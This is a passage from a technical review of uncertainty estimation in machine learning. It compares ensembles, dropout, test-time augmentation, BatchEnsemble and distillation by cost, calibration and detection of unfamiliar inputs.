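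Clarifying a prompt differs from paraphrasing it, because the correct answer may change. If someone asks when "the war" ended, a model might answer 1918 with certainty if the prompt specifies the First World War and 1945 with certainty if it specifies the Second. Treating the two clarified prompts as equally likely ensemble members gives a mutual information of 0.693 nats, even though the model answers both correctly. Asking the user which war they meant would resolve this uncertainty, but more training would not.

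### Drawing several answers from one model

Language models usually choose each token at random from their predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Drawing many answers estimates the output distribution of one trained model, but not how that distribution would change with other training data or another random seed. Suppose one model always answers "Paris" to a question and another, trained with a different seed, always answers "Lyon". Repeated sampling from either model shows no variation, although the two models disagree. Conversely, if someone asks for any prime number, each model may give varied answers even though the models' output distributions are nearly the same.

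The variation in sampled answers also depends on the temperature, which the user can set without changing the trained model. If two answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 changes them to about 0.88 and 0.12. Always taking the most probable token removes the variation.

Sampled answers can still help find mistakes. Gillis and Trappenberg describe semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, so that different wordings of the same answer do not count as uncertainty. They report that it can reliably detect false statements, but caution that it does not estimate a well-defined quantity and is not guaranteed to work equally well with a different model, prompt or subject.

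*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses semantic entropy to measure variation both within one model and between models. For the first, it draws five answers from the model, normally at a temperature of 0.7. For the second, it trains five rank-8 adapters with different seeds and takes one answer from each, always choosing the most probable token. The second measure compares different trained models, although they share their pretraining.

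Taking only one answer from each adapter can exaggerate small differences between them, because it discards their probabilities. If three adapters give "yes" a probability of 0.51 and two give it 0.49, their most likely answers split three to two, and the entropy of that split is 0.67 nats. The mutual information computed from the full probabilities is only about 0.0002 nats, because the five distributions are almost identical. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) computes mutual information in this second way at every token. It then scores an answer by averaging the highest 7 per cent of those values, so that a few uncertain tokens still affect the score when most are predictable.

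## What each method costs, and what cheaper ensembles give up

Bootstrapping and deep ensembles multiply the compute needed for training because every member is a separate network. Monte Carlo dropout and test-time augmentation need only one network, but they often use more forward passes per query (a forward pass runs one input through a network once). In the table, M is the number of networks, T the number of dropout passes and K the number of altered copies of the input.

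| Method | Training | Prediction | Memory | Changes to the usual procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | M runs | M passes | M networks | Resample or reweight the training data |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 run | T passes | 1 network | Train with dropout and leave it on |
| Deep ensemble | M runs | M passes | M networks | Use a new seed for each run |
| Test-time augmentation | 1 run | K passes | 1 network | Choose transformations, and reverse them on the output in segmentation |

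The number of passes is only a rough guide to computing time. If dropout acts only near the end of the network, as in Maganti's study of retinal images, a program can compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the rest. Thirty passes then take little more time than one. Test-time augmentation can't use this shortcut, because each altered copy of the input has to go through every layer.

### When an ensemble becomes cheaper than dropout

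Suppose training a network costs as much as a billion forward passes. This is plausible for an image classifier. Training on one example takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass, so going through a million images 330 times would cost about that much. For n queries, an ensemble of five costs 5 billion + 5n passes, and dropout with 50 passes per query costs 1 billion + 50n. The two are equal when

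n = (5 billion − 1 billion) / (50 − 5) ≈ 89 million

A hospital with 10 million queries would need 1.5 billion passes for dropout and 5.05 billion for the ensemble. For a website with a billion queries, the totals would be 51 billion and 10 billion. Using ten dropout passes per query instead of 50 raises the break-even point to 800 million queries, but makes the estimate noisier.

Running the members side by side shortens the wait, but *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that it does not reduce the total computation or storage. Small networks are a partial exception, because one may use only a fraction of a graphics processor. *TabPack* (2026) stacks the weights of 64 small networks so the processor handles them as one. This gave far more predictions per second than running the networks in turn or as parallel processes, so 64 members can take much less than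 64 times as long as one.

### How many members to use

The answer depends on whether the user wants the spread or the average. If the members' predictions at an input are roughly normally distributed, the typical relative error of the estimated variance is

√(2 / (M − 1))

If the members' predictions are normally distributed, the standard error of the ensemble's variance estimate is 71 per cent of the true variance with five members, 47 per cent with ten and 26 per cent with 30. If the true variance is 4, about nine in ten ensembles of five would give estimates between 0.7 and 9.5. With 30 members, the range would be 2.4 to 5.9. Reducing the standard error to 10 per cent would take 201 members.

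Averaging predictions takes far fewer members than estimating their variance. Averaging five members removes 80 per cent of the seed variance, and averaging ten removes 90 per cent. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) reports an ImageNet loss, after temperature scaling, of 0.935 for one network, 0.823 for five, 0.805 for ten and 0.788 for fifty. Going from one network to five therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement that fifty gave. The usual advice to train five suits people who want better predictions more than people who want an accurate variance at each input.

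A noisy estimate of the spread is good enough for some uses. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) found that, on multiple-choice questions, estimates of epistemic uncertainty from four models were generally about as useful as those from ten. The score covered many questions, so errors on individual questions may have mattered less. Calibration can be harder to stabilise. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) tested shallow ensembles, whose members share everything except the last layer, on the energies and forces of atoms. On one material, barium titanate, the results were occasionally miscalibrated even with 64 members.

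Maganti saw diminishing returns from dropout beyond 20 to 30 passes. The formula implies that 30 passes are enough to estimate dropout's own variance to within about 26 per cent.

### How many networks a cheaper method is worth

Ashukha and colleagues proposed the deep ensemble equivalent as a common scale for methods that use less compute than deep ensembles. A method's score is the smallest number of independently trained networks whose averaged prediction is at least as good as the method's. The researchers applied temperature scaling to every method before comparing losses, because differences in overconfidence could otherwise affect the ranking. To build the scale, they trained 128 networks for each combination of CIFAR dataset and network design, and 50 networks for ImageNet.

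A snapshot ensemble saves several members during a single long training run. The learning rate falls gradually to nearly zero, the program saves a copy of the network, and the rate then jumps back up, which pushes the weights away from the solution they had reached. Each later member therefore starts from the previous member's weights. SWAG also uses one run, but all its members lie around one solution, so they are more alike.

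The table gives the range of scores across the network designs and the two CIFAR datasets. The researchers tested dropout on only two of the four designs.

| Method | CIFAR, 10 members | CIFAR, 100 members | ImageNet, 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 1.9–5.4 | 6.2–100 | 4.2 |
| SWAG | 1.5–4.2 | 2.0–6.0 | not tested |
| Variational inference | 1.0–2.0 | 1.3–2.6 | 1.2 |
| Dropout | 1.0–1.4 | 1.1–1.5 | not tested |

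A hundred dropout passes scored the equivalent of at most one and a half networks in a deep ensemble. On CIFAR-10, much of dropout's apparent advantage over a single network disappeared once both had temperature scaling. The score evaluates only the averaged prediction, not the spread of the individual predictions.

Gillis and Trappenberg write that snapshots typically stay in the same basin of the loss landscape. The CIFAR results suggest they don't always, because the score kept rising almost in proportion to the number of snapshots. On ImageNet the score levelled off, and Ashukha and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen settings were the cause.

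The survey also lists snapshots as requiring one training run, which is true only for a small number of snapshots. In these CIFAR experiments, each snapshot took 40 passes through the data and an ordinary network took 300 or 400. A hundred snapshots therefore require as much training as 10 to 13 separate networks.

On average, snapshots and two similar methods matched deep ensembles on CIFAR with between a fifth and half as much training. But they needed many more members, so prediction took up to 25 times as much compute. In the billion-pass example, a snapshot ensemble that matched five networks with a quarter of their training compute but 25 times their compute per prediction would use more compute overall after about 31 million queries.

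### Adding augmentation to an ensemble

An ensemble can also use test-time augmentation without extra passes by giving each member a different random crop or flip of the image. The table shows the effect on the ImageNet loss, again after temperature scaling.

| | 5 passes | 10 passes | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, altered images | 0.900 | 0.851 | 0.805 |
| Deep ensemble, original image | 0.823 | 0.805 | 0.788 |
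| Deep ensemble, altered images | 0.855 | 0.793 | 0.739 |

One network given 50 altered copies of the image matched ten networks given the original. It needed a tenth of the training but five times as many passes per query, so in the billion-pass example it would use less total compute up to 225 million queries. Variational inference with 50 altered copies also scored 0.805, so its random weights gave no improvement over augmentation alone.

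On ImageNet, test-time augmentation made the ensemble of five networks worse. The random crops can remove much of the image, and five views were apparently too few to make up for the lost detail. With 50 networks, augmentation helped considerably, but only after temperature scaling. On the small CIFAR images, augmentation helped deep ensembles little and sometimes made them slightly worse.

### Members that share weights

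Other methods save memory by training all the members together inside one network. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) provides ready-made versions of the four methods described here, so using them now takes less programming.

BatchEnsemble, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives all members one shared weight matrix W. Each member also has two short lists of numbers, r and s, and its weight in row i and column j is

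W_ij × r_i × s_j

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble needs 1,008,000. Adapters for large language models save memory in a similar way. BatchEnsemble can process all its members in one batch, but it still has to do the arithmetic for each of them. During training, it either gives each member only part of every batch or repeats the examples for each member, which takes longer.

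*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchEnsemble with other methods on CIFAR-10, using pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

| | Single network | Dropout | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
| Disagreement, ordinary images | none | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
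| Disagreement, house numbers | none | 0.122 | 0.010 | 0.277 |
| AUROC, house numbers | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.888 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed, and the method performed much like a single network. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members' weights were also nearly identical. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that each member's own adjustments are small compared with the shared weights, and that the shared training signal overwhelms them. But disagreement alone was not enough for good detection. On house numbers, dropout's members disagreed 12 times as much as BatchEnsemble's, yet dropout's AUROC was no better.

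Zamyatin and colleagues also proved that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight settings that separate networks can reach. The proof is weaker evidence than the measurements, because many weight settings give the same function. Zamyatin and colleagues acknowledge that Wen and colleagues reported better results with larger networks and much longer training.

In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) found that BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles on tabular data and time series. They used ten members and small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units for the tabular data. They suspect that image networks make it harder for members to diverge by reusing the same weights across the whole image, but note that this does not explain the result on handwritten digits, where the network did not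 reuse weights in this way.

Even when two methods predicted equally well, their spreads could differ. On California house prices, Blørstad and colleagues left extreme values of two inputs out of training and put them in the test set. The epistemic variance rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and from 0.001 to 0.386 for the deep ensemble. The larger variance is not necessarily better, because each method's averaged prediction had a mean squared error of only about 0.03. Both spreads overstated that error, the deep ensemble's by much more, though the deep ensemble's spread fairly described how far its individual members' predictions had strayed.

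Multi-input networks produce all the members' predictions in a single forward pass. During training, the network receives several unrelated examples at once and predicts each with a separate output. At prediction time, the user fills every input position with the same example and compares the outputs. The members share the middle layers, so they can differ only if the network has enough spare capacity to keep their computations separate.

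Masksembles resemble dropout, but use a small fixed set of masks in both training and prediction. Each mask defines one member. The user chooses how much the masks overlap, between complete overlap, which makes the members identical, and no overlap, which makes them almost separate networks. Less overlap leaves each member with fewer units.

Packed-Ensembles share no weights between members. They divide each layer into separate groups, so several narrower networks run side by side in one program. A layer that connects 400 units to 400 others has 160,000 weights, and four separate layers that each connect 200 units to 200 others have the same total. Four half-width networks therefore need about as much memory and computation as one full-width network. The members can differ more freely than BatchEnsemble's, but each is less powerful than the original network. An alternative that uses the same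 resources is to keep one wide network, which Abe and colleagues found can match an ensemble of smaller ones.

### Distillation into one network

Distillation reduces prediction to a single pass. The user trains an ensemble, then trains one more network, called the student, to reproduce the ensemble's averaged predictions. In the billion-pass example with five members, training takes 6 billion passes and each query takes one, so beyond 250 million queries, distillation takes fewer passes in total than keeping the ensemble.

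The student learns the members' average prediction but not how much they disagreed. In the earlier example of two inputs with the same average, the student would learn to predict 0.5 for both, whether or not the members had agreed.

A distilled student network with a separate output for each ensemble member can preserve the members' disagreement, at least on the inputs used for distillation. Its training doesn't force those outputs to differ as the original members' would on unfamiliar inputs. Ashukha and colleagues left distillation out of their comparison, so it has no score on their scale.

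### Cost and quality in recent comparisons

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate methods on how well they detect unfamiliar inputs and on calibration. Deep ensembles rate high on both. Dropout, SWAG, Masksembles and snapshot ensembles rate in the middle, and BatchEnsemble rates low on both. Networks with a shared body and several outputs, including multi-input networks, rate low to middling on detection and in the middle on calibration. The ratings combine studies that used different networks and data, and those for snapshot ensembles and shared-body networks are partly guesses based on how the methods work. BatchEnsemble's low rating is based on image experiments by Zamyatin and colleagues, so it may be too low for tabular data and time series.

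Whether an ensemble is worth the extra computation also depends on the task. In the ImageNet tests in *probly*, a single network was highly competitive at deciding which predictions to withhold, but deep ensembles were clearly better at recognising inputs very different from the training data.

In Chavare's crash simulations, a deep ensemble gave worse intervals than dropout despite using ten training runs instead of one. The ensemble made ten passes per query and dropout made 50. Dropout's bands of two standard deviations always contained the true displacement, but the ensemble's did so at only 42 per cent of time steps. The ensemble's bands were also narrower, averaging 7.7 millimetres compared with 13.8 for dropout.

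In two of the five tests, nine of the ten networks predicted almost the same wrong curve, and the bands contained the true value at only 5 and 6 per cent of time steps. In the other three, coverage reached 65 to 67 per cent, largely because one badly trained network widened the bands. Dropout's wider bands happened to cover its errors, but all the tests measured a single point on the beam, and three of the five used a steel thickness outside the stated range of designs.

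Chavare reports an average error of 2.89 per cent for the ensemble and 4.50 per cent for dropout. The ensemble's figure is the average of the ten networks' separate errors, nine of which were between 2.45 and 2.50 per cent. The gap therefore comes from training without dropout, and one ordinary network would have given most of the improvement.

An engineer would probably query such a model thousands of times, not tens of millions, so training takes up nearly all of the computing time. Each extra network took about an hour to train on a fast graphics processor, whereas a real crash simulation took 15 minutes on a desktop computer. Running a few more simulations and comparing them with one network's predictions would have exposed the shared bias in much less time than training nine more networks.
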